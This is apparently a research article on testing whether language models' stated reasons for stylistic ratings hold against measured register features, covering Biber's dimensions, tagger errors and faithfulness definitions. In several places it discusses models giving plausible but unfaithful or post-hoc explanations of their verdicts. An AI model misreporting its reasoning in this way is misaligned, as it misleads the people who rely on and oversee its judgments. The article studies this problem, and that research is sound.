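# Checking language models' explanations of their stylistic judgments against measured register features

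## Registers, self-explanations and what it means for an explanation to be faithful

People ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to mark essays, rate how formal a letter is, or guess whether a person or a machine wrote a paragraph. When asked, a model will also give reasons for its judgment, and many of these concern features one can count, such as long sentences, passive verbs and abstract nouns. Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of real texts, have counted the same features for decades to describe how speech and writing change with the situation. Their counts might therefore be used to check the model's reasons.

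Take two sentences in the manner of committee minutes:

> The implementation of the revised procedure was approved by the committee in March. Objections to the allocation of funds were noted, and further consideration was deferred.

Suppose a model rates this paragraph as very formal, 9 out of 10, and gives as its reason the many abstract nouns and passives. (An abstract noun names an action, quality or idea, like *allocation*. A passive makes the thing acted upon the subject, so the sentence can leave out who noted the objections.)

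Whether the reason is true of the text can be checked by hand. All three main verbs in the twenty-six-word paragraph are passive, and at least five of its nouns are abstract. Whether that amounts to "many" depends on what is usual in other texts, but the reason looks sound. An explanation has textual accuracy when what it claims about the text is true.

Whether the nouns and passives affected the model's verdict is a separate question. The model might have given a 9 to any text that mentions a committee and the allocation of funds. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what led the model to its verdict, which can't be determined by rereading the minutes. It is plausible if the person reading it finds it convincing, and most people who remember their school grammar would find this one convincing.

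An explanation can be true, convincing or faithful without being all three. A reason can be true and convincing but unfaithful if it had no effect on the rating. It can also be faithful but false. For example, a model might misread *was tired* as a passive, raise its rating for that reason, and then cite a passive in its explanation. And if the rating actually depended on a curly apostrophe, the faithful explanation would convince nobody.

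Part of this vocabulary predates today's chatbots. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticised researchers in natural language processing (NLP) for conflating plausibility with faithfulness. Their worst case was a judge who trusts a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, added a check for what they called factuality, which is whether an explanation is correctly grounded in the passage the model has read. This is the closest precursor of textual accuracy. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues studied the reasoning that models write out before they answer. According to Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, they inserted a biasing cue into the question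 and checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) and Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, applied the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness to models' explanations of their own output.

### Register, genre and style

Linguists use "style" more narrowly than most people do. Biber and Conrad's *Register, Genre, and Style* treats its three title terms as three ways of looking at the same texts. A register is a variety of language that goes with a particular situation of use, such as conversation, news reports or academic prose. To describe one, a linguist sets out the situation, finds the words and structures that are especially common in it, and then explains why they suit the situation. People in conversation address each other, so they use *I*, *we*, *you* and questions often.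 A news reporter addresses nobody in particular and seldom has reason to mention private feelings, so news has few of these. Both registers use nouns and pronouns, but conversation has a higher rate of pronouns and a lower rate of nouns than news. Registers can be broad, like academic prose, or narrow, like the methods sections of medical research articles.

Genre, in this scheme, concerns the conventions that shape a complete text, such as the way a letter begins. Such a convention may occur only once in a text, so a rate will not reveal it. Studies of style and register examine the same kind of feature, such as passives, and count it in much the same way. Biber and Conrad (2009) explain in *Analyzing linguistic features and their functions* that register studies interpret the counts in relation to the situation, while style studies relate them to the aesthetic effects that a particular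 author achieves.

The register approach rests on the claim that register features are functional. They are frequent in a register because they suit its purposes and circumstances, and convention alone does not account for them. Biber and Conrad argue that the situation comes first, so people use many pronouns and questions because they are in a conversation. The passives in the minutes fit this account well enough, because minutes record what happened to the objections, and who wrote them down does not matter. But if one situation calls for several features, they will tend to occur together, which makes it hard to tell which of them a model responded to.

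Other scholars draw these distinctions differently or doubt that they can be drawn. The survey *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) found no agreement on what separates genre from register, or either from style. It notes that a formal register can appear in academic prose or in a sonnet. Gracheva (2023) notes that texts in the same register differ a good deal in their situations, and that the situation can change within a single text.

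NLP researchers use the word "style" even more loosely. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (Yang and Carpuat, 2025) observes that they apply it to almost any general attribute of a text, including whether it is positive or negative, and that formality is properly closer to register. The paper also draws on the linguist Jack Grieve, who argues in *Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis* that even the personal habits scholars use to identify an author amount to writing in a slightly different register. If Grieve is right, register features are a sensible place to look even when a model is judging who wrote a text. Here, a stylistic judgment is any judgment a model makes about how a text is written, whether linguists would class it as style or register.

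### Reasons before and after the verdict

A self-explanation is a model's stated reasons, in words, for its own verdict. Madsen and colleagues use the term because the same model makes the prediction and writes the justification, whereas in earlier work a separate program usually did the explaining. One can ask the model why it called the minutes formal, which words mattered, or what the smallest edit is that would make it call them informal.

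The order matters, because a language model produces its output piece by piece and each piece depends on what came before. Sun writes the two possible orders as pairs of probabilities. Let *x* be the text, *y* the verdict and *z* the explanation, and read "~" as "drawn from":

- Verdict first: *y* ~ p(*y* | *x*), then *z* ~ p(*z* | *x*, *y*)
- Explanation first: *z* ~ p(*z* | *x*), then *y* ~ p(*y* | *x*, *z*)

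When the model gives its verdict first, the verdict depends only on the text. The model has already written the 9 before it begins to discuss passives, so the explanation cannot have influenced the rating and can at best correctly describe a judgment already made. When the explanation comes first, the model bases its verdict on both the text and the explanation, and the sentence about passives may itself raise the rating.

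An explanation need not be faithful just because the model writes it before the verdict. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for an answer that the model has settled on before it writes the first word of its reasoning. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, raise the further possibility that asking for reasons may change the decision. A model that has to justify its rating might return an 8 where it would otherwise have returned a 9, and its explanation would then be for a different verdict from the one somebody wanted to understand.

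### Why the actual reasons are out of reach

A model computes its rating through an enormous number of multiplications and additions, none of which is labelled "passive". Madsen and colleagues write that the models are too complex for people to analyse by hand, so the ground truth is inaccessible. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier argued that people cannot grade an explanation for faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. People who are asked to grade it anyway judge its plausibility instead. Every existing test is therefore a proxy that rests on assumptions, and Sun considers it unsettled whether these proxies measure faithfulness or something narrower, such as whether a model's outputs agree with one another.

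Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model has no privileged view of its own workings, because a self-explanation comes out of the same process as the verdict, without access to any information about that process. Madsen and colleagues argue that since the same network produces both, the explanation could in principle draw on whatever produced the verdict, or simulate it. They add that the verdict and explanation could also match without any self-knowledge, if the model imitates people well enough both when it judges and when it explains. This could happen with formality. Human readers tend to hear passives as formal, and style guides describe them that way, so a model could have learned to judge passives as formal and, separately, to give the textbook reason.

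The newest attempt to look past a model's stated reasons describes its activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes as it processes a text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic train one copy of a model to turn an activation into an English description and another copy to turn the description back into an activation. The closer the reconstructed activation is to the original, the better the description scores. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Šekrst and Geld object that a good score shows only that the description contains enough information to pick out the activation. The description may still be wrong about what the activation does. For example, "Official minutes, many passives" might let the second copy reconstruct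 the activation very well even if the passives contribute nothing to the model's style rating.

Šekrst and Geld prefer to check explanations by intervention, in which a researcher changes one of the model's internal states and sees whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. This check does not depend on the explanation, so a wrong explanation can fail it. They concede that it takes a lot of human effort for every prompt.

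Researchers can't observe a model's reasons directly, so they have to decide what counts as evidence of them, and their definitions of faithfulness differ. The test in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) is whether an explanation mentions the true causal factors. If someone inserts text into the input, a faithful explanation should mention the insertion if and only if it changes the decision. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. For each concept in the input, they measure how much the model's answers shift, on average, when that concept changes and the rest stays fixed, and how often the model's explanations cite the concept as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two measures across concepts. Omissions also count under this definition, because an explanation that never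 mentions the subject of the minutes implies that the subject made no difference.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. The two approaches can give different results for the minutes. "It has many passives" may help an observer guess which other documents the model will call formal, because official documents tend to have many passives, even if the passives don't affect the model's judgment. The causal reading is more natural for explanations that name a particular feature, since "because of the passives" is a claim that the passives affected the judgment. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any explanation simplifies, and so will misdescribe the model on some inputs. They ask for a graded standard under which an explanation can be faithful enough to be useful.

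### Why style looks like a favourable case

Many of the reasons models give are hard to check even against the input. A model that ranks two applicants for a nursing job may cite one applicant's compassionate personality, but no instrument can measure how much compassion a paragraph contains. Ye and Durrett had this problem with one of their three datasets, which asked whether one everyday sentence follows from another. The explanations relied on common knowledge so often that Ye and Durrett could not grade them as true or false of the input, so they did not assess factuality for that dataset.

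Stylistic reasons are often easier to check. A program can find passives, first-person pronouns and long sentences, though with some errors, and compare their rates with those in other texts. This requires neither the model nor a person's judgment of whether the explanation sounds right, which Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep out of the evaluation. The program also works as easily on a thousand texts as on one, and it gives researchers specific features to alter.

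Some stylistic reasons don't correspond to a single count. When Yang and Carpuat had models describe the style of Reddit posts, the labels included *sarcastic*, *polished*, *playful* and *irreverent*, none of which can be measured by counting one feature. Nobody seems to have measured what share of the reasons models give in ordinary use can be counted. Even for a reason as concrete as "many passives", the count only describes the minutes. Learning how the passives affected the model's rating requires comparing its ratings of many texts, or rewriting the minutes in the active voice and asking it to rate them again.

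## How register features are measured and how reliable the measurements are

Checking a reason like "many passives" requires counting the passives in a text and knowing how many are usual. Douglas Biber developed the standard method for English in *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988). He counted 67 register features in texts from 23 registers, found groups of features that rise and fall together, and used the groups to place each text on a few continuous scales. Linguists call this multidimensional analysis. Argamon (2019), in *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis*, contrasts it with programs that sort texts into fixed categories such as news stories and editorials. Multidimensional analysis can show that a letter is slightly narrative and very personal without anyone deciding what kind of letter it is.

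### From a text to a dimension score

A tagger labels each word with its part of speech, and rules then combine the labels to find constructions. For example, a form of *be* followed by a past participle, perhaps with *not* or an adverb in between, counts as a passive. Some features need only a word list, such as private verbs, which express thoughts and feelings that nobody else can observe and include *think*, *know*, *hope* and *feel*. Biber's 67 features also include tenses, pronouns, relative clauses, contractions and hedges such as *maybe*.

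The program then divides each count by the number of words in the text and multiplies by 1,000, so that texts of different lengths can be compared. For example, five prepositions in 26 words is a rate of 192 per 1,000 words. A couple of features aren't rates, such as average word length and the type/token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

These rates can't simply go into one sum. *Conversation and speech in American English*, a textbook case study that takes the reader through the whole procedure, gives averages for 125 American texts. Ordinary nouns occur about 210 times per 1,000 words and hedges about once, so a sum of raw rates would mostly measure nouns. Standardising gives every feature equal weight, as the University of Bamberg's *Dimension scores* explains:

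z = (rate − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation come from a reference corpus. The standard deviation describes how far texts typically lie from the mean, so a text with a z-score of +1 is above the mean by that typical distance.

The analyst next looks for features that occur together by computing the correlation between every pair of features across all the texts in the corpus. For example, texts with many contractions also tend to have many *I*s and *you*s, and relatively few long words. The analyst then uses factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying variables, called factors, that would account for these correlations. Each feature has a loading on each factor, a number for how strongly, and in which direction, the feature varies with the factor.

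Some of this depends on the analyst, who has to decide how many factors to keep and where to put the cut-offs. CMU TextStat's *Introduction to the mda.biber R package* describes the usual settings. The software drops any feature whose correlations with all the others fall below 0.20. It then applies a "promax rotation", an adjustment that makes each feature load mainly on one factor while letting the factors themselves correlate. Only features with loadings beyond 0.35 enter the score:

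dimension score = sum of the z-scores of features with positive loadings − sum of the z-scores of features with negative loadings

Under this rule a feature with a loading of 0.9 and one with a loading of 0.4 count the same. Finally, the analyst looks at which features ended up together, reads texts from both ends of the scale, and gives the dimension a name. Biber's six are:

| Dimension | Features that raise the score | Features that lower it |
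|---|---|---|
| 1. Involved versus informational production | private verbs, contractions, present tense, *I* and *you*, omitted *that*, hedges | nouns, long words, prepositions, varied vocabulary, adjectives before nouns |
| 2. Narrative versus non-narrative concerns | past tense, *he*, *she* and *they*, verbs of saying | none |
| 3. Explicit versus situation-dependent reference | relative clauses with *who* or *which*, nominalisations, phrases joined by *and* | adverbs of time and place, other adverbs |
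| 4. Overt expression of persuasion | infinitives, *will*, *should* and *must*, *if*, verbs such as *urge* | none |
| 5. Abstract versus non-abstract information | passives, linking words such as *however* and *therefore* | none |
| 6. Online informational elaboration | *that*-clauses, *this* or *those* before a noun | none |

"Online" here means produced in real time, and nominalisations are nouns ending in *-tion*, *-ment*, *-ness* or *-ity*. Biber tentatively proposed a seventh dimension, academic hedging, for which the case study uses only the verbs *seem* and *appear*.

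The first dimension has by far the most features, with 23 that raise the score in the case study and five that lower it. People in conversation address each other and often talk about what they think, and they have no time to plan, so they shorten words and leave out *that*. Being able to revise lets writers pack information into nouns, adjectives and prepositional phrases, and choose more precise words. Texts with many features from one set tend to have few from the other, so the two sets sit at opposite ends of one scale. The average score in the case study is +28.96 for conversations, +14.63 for lectures, sermons and meetings, and −9.24 for academic prose.

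### A worked example

Here are the committee minutes again, followed by an invented spoken version of roughly the same news. Each has 26 words, counting each contraction as one word.

> The implementation of the revised procedure was approved by the committee in March. Objections to the allocation of funds were noted, and further consideration was deferred.

> I think they said yes to the new plan in March. But you know I don't like where the money's going, so they're talking about it.

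The means and standard deviations below are the figures the case study published for its own 125 texts, and they differ from Biber's 1988 norms. The table covers seven of the 28 features on the first dimension. Each cell for the two passages gives the count, the rate per 1,000 words and the z-score.

| Feature | Mean (standard deviation) | Minutes | Spoken version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns | 18.42 (20.26) | 0; 0; −0.91 | 2; 76.9; +2.89 |
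| Second-person pronouns | 8.69 (12.54) | 0; 0; −0.69 | 1; 38.5; +2.37 |
| Contractions | 11.04 (15.72) | 0; 0; −0.70 | 3; 115.4; +6.64 |
| Private verbs | 13.08 (8.50) | 0; 0; −1.54 | 2; 76.9; +7.51 |
| Nouns other than nominalisations | 209.61 (71.20) | 4; 153.8; −0.78 | 3; 115.4; −1.32 |
| Prepositions | 95.02 (31.70) | 5; 192.3; +3.07 | 3; 115.4; +0.64 |
| Average word length in letters | 4.58 (0.69) | 5.58; +1.44 | 3.69; −1.29 |

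The partial score is the sum for the four features that raise it minus the sum for the three that lower it. For the minutes, this is −3.84 − 3.73 = −7.57, and for the spoken version it is 19.41 − (−1.97) = +21.38. As expected, the minutes score as informational and the spoken version as involved.

The minutes are full of nouns, but their z-score for nouns is below average because Biber's scheme counts nouns ending in *-tion* or *-tions* separately, as nominalisations on the third dimension. Half of the eight nouns in the minutes have these endings. Passives belong to the fifth dimension. So if a model calls the minutes formal because of their "many abstract nouns and passives", the first dimension doesn't directly measure either feature, even though it separates the two passages very well. Checking that explanation requires the individual feature counts.

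Some of these z-scores are also unreasonably large. In a passage this short, one extra *think* would add 4.5 points to the score. The minutes contain only one passive with *by*, yet it gives that feature a z-score of 30.

### Tools and variants

Biber's own tagger is not public, so most researchers use a reconstruction. Nini wrote the Multidimensional Analysis Tagger (MAT), a free program that tags a text, plots it on Biber's dimensions and finds the closest of Biber's text types. A Lancaster University guide warns that results are fully comparable with the 1988 dimensions only if they come from Biber's tagger, and suggests MAT as the substitute. Le Foll and Shakir report in *The Multi-Feature Tagger of English (MFTE)* that MAT reproduces the 1988 tagger with only very minor differences. But Biber's tagger has changed a good deal since 1988, and outsiders can't reproduce the newer studies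 that rely on it. Le Foll and Shakir's open-source tagger, the MFTE, counts 74 features and has an optional set of more than 70 others.

The R package pseudobibeR extracts Biber's 67 features. Colando, Franke and colleagues (2026) used it on 1,619 student reports in *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing*. Alkiek, Zhu and colleagues (2025) released two more tools in *Neurobiber*: BiberPlus, a rule-based program with 96 features, and Neurobiber, a neural network trained on BiberPlus's output. Neurobiber runs up to 56 times as fast as an existing open-source tagger, but it only predicts whether each feature is present in a stretch of text. A paragraph with one passive gets the same label as a paragraph with six, so Neurobiber could check "uses the passive" but not "uses many passives". Its F1 score of about 0.97 (F1 combines how many labels are right with how many instances the program finds)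 measures agreement with BiberPlus, so the score would not reveal a construction that BiberPlus systematically misses and Neurobiber has learned to miss as well.

Other languages need their own features and factor analysis. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) uses a Czech model with 137 features and eight dimensions. A few of the dimensions resemble Biber's, such as "spontaneous versus prepared". Others, such as "polythematic versus monothematic", have no obvious English counterpart, so a researcher can't apply the six English scales to a Czech text.

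Dimension scores also throw information away, since two texts can reach the same total through different features. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, keep all 67 features and compare whole collections of texts. Each text becomes a point in a space with 67 axes, standardised against human texts from the same register. A function *k* gives any two points a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as they move apart. For a human collection *X* and a machine collection *Y*, the squared Maximum Mean Discrepancy is:

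MMD² = average *k* within *X* + average *k* within *Y* − 2 × average *k* between *X* and *Y*

If the two collections are alike, a human text resembles the machine texts about as much as it resembles other human texts, and the distance is close to zero. Since two human samples also differ a little, Nieth and colleagues repeatedly split their human texts into two sets and measured the distance between them. The measure detects differences in spread and in combinations of features that averages would hide. However, it applies only to collections and doesn't identify which features are responsible, so Nieth and colleagues use Biber's dimensions and the individual features to interpret their distances.

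Readability formulas are much simpler. The best known, Rudolf Flesch's Reading Ease, uses two ratios:

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Higher scores mean easier text. The minutes score about 37 and the spoken version about 96. Both average 13 words per sentence, so the difference comes entirely from syllables. Putting the minutes into the active voice would change the score only by changing the length of the words or sentences. A formula like this can check a claim about long words or long sentences, but it is weaker evidence that a text is hard to read. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 measures, from simple counts to language models, with readability labels in five English datasets. The rank correlations for Reading Ease ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 in absolute value, where 1 is perfect agreement. On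 four of the datasets, some cruder count, such as the number of difficult words, did as well or better. Language models that rated the texts directly came closest to the labels, with correlations of up to 0.73. The reasons people wrote in one of the datasets help explain the gap. People mostly mentioned vocabulary, but also examples, depth and the school year in which pupils meet a topic.

### What the counts pick up in model-written text

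These methods find consistent differences between groups of texts whose origin is known, which is one reason to trust them. Reinhart and colleagues (2025), whose corpus Colando and colleagues describe, gave language models roughly the first 500 words of each human text and asked for the next 500 in the same style. The models used more nominalisations than the human writers, and more present participial clauses, such as "having a dog" or "writing a letter". Nieth and colleagues found the same two tendencies in seven open models across five registers, except in stories written by one family of models. Their main prompts described the situation and gave no human text to continue, so the tendencies don't depend on the continuation set-up.

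Text from every model that Nieth and colleagues tested differed more from the human texts than two human samples differ from each other, and conversation was the hardest register to imitate. A simple classifier that used only the register features classified text as human or machine with 88 percent accuracy across all registers combined and 99 percent accuracy for conversation.

Milička and colleagues ran the continuation test on 16 models that were current in 2025, using a balanced corpus of British English. Most of the models moved texts towards the informational end of the first dimension but barely moved them on the second and sixth. In the human texts, the second part scored on average 1.5 points lower on the first dimension than the opening did, so people evidently become less involved as they go on. The human continuation is therefore the right comparison for a model's continuation,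 because a comparison with the human opening would attribute part of that drift to the model.

*Register alignment of ChatGPT-generated academic texts* (2026) compares 100 texts by ChatGPT with 100 by people, covering journal articles and textbooks in biology and history. ChatGPT imitated journal articles fairly well, but its biology textbook writing was often like that of a journal article, too dense and technical for students.

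A measured difference in register features can have more than one possible cause. In Colando and colleagues' study, statistics students' reports became more like both machine text and professional statisticians' articles after chatbots spread. Either help from chatbots or improvement in the students' own writing could explain the counts.

### Tagger errors

Taggers make mistakes, and an overall accuracy figure hides most of them. The two measures that matter are precision, the share of a tagger's labels that are correct, and recall, the share of real instances it finds. Le Foll and Shakir had annotators check 61,154 labels in 60 British and American texts. Overall precision was 97.13 percent, excluding punctuation and unclear cases.

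At 97 percent accuracy per word, a 25-word sentence has less than an even chance of being entirely right (0.97 to the 25th power is about 0.47). Easy words like *the* and *I* also raise the average, so accuracy on harder words is lower. Twelve of the 74 features missed the target of 90 percent on precision, recall or both. The worst were stranded prepositions (*where did you get it from*), imperatives, omitted *that*, *wh*-questions, non-finite past participles and passives with *get*. Three of these six belong to Biber's first dimension, the scale with the most features.

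How much labeling errors matter depends on the claim being checked. The measured count equals the true count multiplied by recall and divided by precision. With a precision of 95 percent and a recall of 80 percent, the program's count of passives would be only 84 percent of the true count. With both at 90 percent, the total is right even though some of the labels are on the wrong words. That is accurate enough to check a claim that a text has many passives, but not a claim that a particular quoted phrase is a passive.

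*Conversation and speech in American English* assumes that errors are spread evenly over its files, so that comparisons between genres remain fair. Le Foll and Shakir's results count against this. Their tagger mislabelled 3.4 percent of items in speech and 2.1 percent in fiction, and it was least accurate on text messages and social media posts. Errors also cluster in particular texts and topics. Le Foll and Shakir cite an evaluation by Wood (2023) in which Biber's tagger, before any manual correction, was much less accurate on statutes for several features, including agentless passives (those without a *by* phrase). They also cite Picoral and colleagues (2021), who compared three taggers on four features and found discrepancies large enough to change a study's conclusions. Checking explanations of legal or official prose would need a hand-checked sample of passives from that kind of prose.

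Some disagreements are about definitions. *So* and *like* have so many uses in conversation that Le Foll and Shakir's tagger gives each its own category, and users have to separate the uses themselves or drop the counts. In *was tired*, *tired* can be an adjective or a participle depending on the context, and grammarians disagree about some such cases.

### Usual compared with what?

A text's z-score depends on the texts used to calculate the mean. The case study's 125 texts are 31 conversations, 14 speeches and 80 samples of academic prose, so its averages lean towards academic writing. Its figures for nominalisations work out at roughly 34 per 1,000 words in academic prose, 13 in speeches and 3 in conversation, with an overall mean of 23.77. A letter with 20 per 1,000 would be slightly below average for the whole corpus, with a z-score of −0.22. It would have few abstract nouns for academic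 prose, but about seven times the usual number for conversation. The claim that the letter has "many abstract nouns" would therefore be true compared with conversation, but false compared with academic prose or the whole corpus.

Nieth and colleagues avoid part of this problem by standardising each text against its own register. That suits their question, which is whether a machine's news report resembles a human one, but it would work less well for the minutes. If minutes usually contain many passives, a typical set would have a z-score near zero against other minutes, although a reader who calls it formal is presumably comparing it with English in general. When a model calls a text formal, its output rarely specifies the comparison.

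A tutorial from SIGIL, a statistics course for linguists, shows that many of Biber's features remain skewed after standardising, with outliers far beyond three standard deviations. In the case study, omitted *that* has a mean of 2.72 per 1,000 words, a standard deviation of 6.14 and a maximum of 64.05. A text that never omits *that* has a z-score of −0.44, and the most extreme text has a z-score of about +10. A score two standard deviations above the mean therefore can't be assumed to mark roughly the top 2 percent of texts, as it would in a normal distribution. It is safer to judge whether a rate is high by the share of reference texts that have a higher one.

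### The names of the dimensions

Factor analysis produces lists of features, and people supply the names. The names are sensible, and some evidence suggests that the main contrasts are real. Argamon reports that Biber's factors have emerged again from other, diverse corpora. Alkiek and colleagues applied a related technique, principal component analysis, to web texts, and one component matched the contrast between involved and informational writing. Other components grouped texts differently from Biber's scheme. One put short stories with speeches, interviews and some opinion pieces, apparently because narrative and personal stance share features.

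The name of a score can also suggest more than its features measure. In the case study, conversation scores higher than public speech on "abstract information", a result the text calls surprising. That score is based on passives, linking words and a few subordinate clauses, none of which measures whether people are talking about abstract things.

Sources can disagree even about which end of a scale is positive. In the case study, higher scores on the third dimension indicate more explicit reference, which fits the relative clauses and nominalisations that raise the score, but the summary table by Milička and colleagues puts situation-dependent reference at the positive end. Anyone who combined the two sets of scores without checking the features would get this dimension backwards. The case study also gives conversation two different scores on this dimension, −6.63 in one table and +1.10 in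 another. The feature scores add up to −6.63.

For checking explanations, then, a high score on involvement is weaker evidence than a count of 12 contractions. The dimension helps with loose descriptions such as "conversational", which no single count can capture. It helps less with "formal", because passives, nominalisations and contractions all affect formality but belong to three different dimensions. Argamon notes that the features cover local word choice and grammar and leave out discourse structure, so they can't be used to check a reason like "it builds to a clear conclusion".

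### Short texts

Measurements are least reliable for short texts, and people often ask models about texts of only a paragraph or two. Suppose a writer uses some feature 20 times per 1,000 words on average. A 150-word text by that writer has an expected count of 0.15 × 20 = 3. If the occurrences are independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of about 1.7. About one such text in five will have at most one instance, a measured rate of 6.7 or less per 1,000 words, and about one in five will have at least five, a rate of 33 or more, even though the writer's habits haven't changed. The variation is larger still when features cluster, as they often do in real prose because, for example, one passive makes another more likely.

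| Length in words | Expected count | Standard deviation | As a share of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3 | 1.7 | 58% |
| 400 | 8 | 2.8 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 4.5 | 22% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 10 | 10% |

Nieth and colleagues say that their features become stable from 400 tokens (roughly, words). That is reasonable for their purpose, because they compare sets of 600 texts. Each set contains about 240,000 words, and at that size the chance error in an average rate is between 1 and 2 percent. A single 400-word text is still a noisy sample of anyone's style.

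A 150-word paragraph is far too short to support a claim about its writer, such as "This author favours the passive", but a claim about the paragraph itself, such as "This paragraph contains three passives", can be checked by counting. A claim that it contains "many" passives is harder to check because it requires a comparison with other texts. In the case study, whose texts average about 4,000 words, agentless passives have a mean of 7.61 per 1,000 words and a standard deviation of 5.18. By that standard, a 150-word paragraph with one agentless passive has a z-score of −0.18, one with two has +1.10 and one with three has +2.39, so a single verb can move a paragraph from about average to well above it.

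These z-scores are too extreme because the standard deviation comes from long texts, in which most of the chance variation has averaged out. In 150-word texts, chance alone would give the rates a standard deviation of about 7.1 per 1,000 words. Combining this with the variation between texts raises the standard deviation to about 8.8, and the z-score for three passives drops from 2.39 to 1.41. The simplest remedy is to cut the reference corpus into passages as long as the text in question and compare the text with those.

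Rare features distort dimension scores the most. Clauses like *what I mean* in *you know what I mean* occur 0.45 times per 1,000 words in the case study, so most 150-word passages have none. A passage with one gets a z-score above 10 for that feature, which is more than a third of the average first-dimension score of a whole conversation. BiberPlus partly addresses this with a mode that records only whether each feature occurs in each stretch of text. If a feature occurs in two of five 100-word stretches, its value is 0.4. This reduces the outliers but ignores how often the feature occurs within each stretch.

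### Language models as annotators

A language model might do the tagging itself. Models can take context into account where rules fail, and a researcher can define a new category in plain English. Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, tested 48 models on nine tasks. Three of the tasks are close to register analysis:

- **Uses of *like* in conversation.** The best results were around 95 percent, against 98 percent for expert human annotators. The models had trouble finding clause boundaries where speakers interrupt each other.
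- **Adverbial *-ing* clauses in news reports**, sorted into three types. The best run got all but 6 of 318 right, and even small models exceeded 90 percent. Tichý and colleagues also found two errors and 15 debatable cases in their own answer key.
- **Parts of speech in 18th-century letters**, with 139 labels and erratic spelling. The best accuracy was about 97 percent, against 94 percent for CLAWS, a conventional tagger. When every label counted equally, however rare, the best score fell to about 87 percent.

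On tasks like these, current models are about as good as trained people and sometimes better than the older software. They are less consistent than a rule-based tagger, which gives the same answer every time. Repeated runs of one model, GLM-5.1, agreed at about 0.9 at its normal settings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Another model gave identical answers across runs when its randomness was turned down.

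This is of limited use for checking explanations, for two reasons. First, the model only has to classify a word or clause that the benchmark has already marked. A model that can identify a marked passive may still miscount the passives in a paragraph when it has to find them itself. Second, the check is circular if the same model does the tagging. If the model labels *was tired* a passive when explaining its rating, it may well make the same mistake when tagging, and the false explanation would then pass the check.

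## What a measured feature can and cannot show about a stated reason

A count can show that a reason is true of the text, but whether the reason is faithful depends on the person or model that gave the verdict.

Suppose a model rates a letter as informal and gives "frequent contractions" as its reason. There are four possibilities:

| | What the model took for contractions affected the rating | It had no effect on the rating |
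|---|---|---|
| **True:** the letter has six contractions | If someone writes the contractions out in full, the model rates the letter as less informal. | The model gives the same rating with the contractions written out, because it is responding to the opening *Hi*. |
| **False:** the letter has none | The model mistakes possessives such as *the neighbour's dog* for contractions, and they raise its rating. | Nothing in the letter resembles a contraction. The model responds to *Hi* and then gives a stock reason for calling a letter informal. |

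Counting the contractions shows whether the stated reason is true of the letter, and so which row a case belongs to. The column depends on whether that reason affected the model's judgment, which can't be determined from the letter. A true reason that had no effect is the most likely to mislead, because a reader who checks the letter will find six contractions and trust the explanation more.

In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) had the model DeepSeek-R1 label film reviews, news stories and short descriptions of things such as albums and companies, and explain each label. Patil used a much simpler classifier, trained separately, to identify which words counted for or against a label. DeepSeek-R1's explanations mentioned more of the supporting words when its label was right, and more of the contradicting words when it was wrong. Patil treats this as agreement with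 outside evidence, not as a measure of faithfulness. Deleting the strongest supporting words from the news stories left DeepSeek-R1 with an accuracy of 84.8 percent, against 85.4 percent after random deletions, so it could label them almost as accurately without those words.

### When the judge misreads the text

The letter with the possessives is the hard case because its explanation is wrong about the text but correctly describes how the model judged it. A researcher who discards every explanation that the feature count contradicts will therefore discard some like this one.

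To check whether the model misread possessives as contractions, the researcher can ask it in a new session to list the contractions in the letter, without mentioning the rating. The researcher can also replace *the neighbour's dog* with *the dog next door* and ask for a new rating. If the model lists the possessives and its informality rating drops after the edit, it probably misread them. The edit alone wouldn't show this, because the rating would also drop if the model treated apostrophes as informal. Using the judge as its own tagger would be circular in a check of textual accuracy, but it is useful here because the researcher is looking for the judge's mistakes.

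*JudgeProfile* (2026) separates perception from weighting on a larger scale. It covers 19 LLM judges, which are language models used to rate or compare texts. For each judge, it fits a regression that predicts the judge's overall verdicts from its own perceptions of 87 attributes. Two judges' verdicts can then differ because the judges perceive a text's attributes differently or because they weight them differently.

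An overall verdict may influence the perceptions given as reasons for it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the warm version found the teacher's accent, appearance and mannerisms attractive, while most of those who saw the cold version found the same traits irritating. Students who saw the cold version then insisted that these traits had made them dislike the teacher, when in fact their dislike had made the traits irritating. Similarly, a model that finds a text informal overall might report contractions it would otherwise have overlooked. That overall impression doesn't affect a tagger's count, so it is worth having both the count and the model's own perceptions.

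### Judgment analysis

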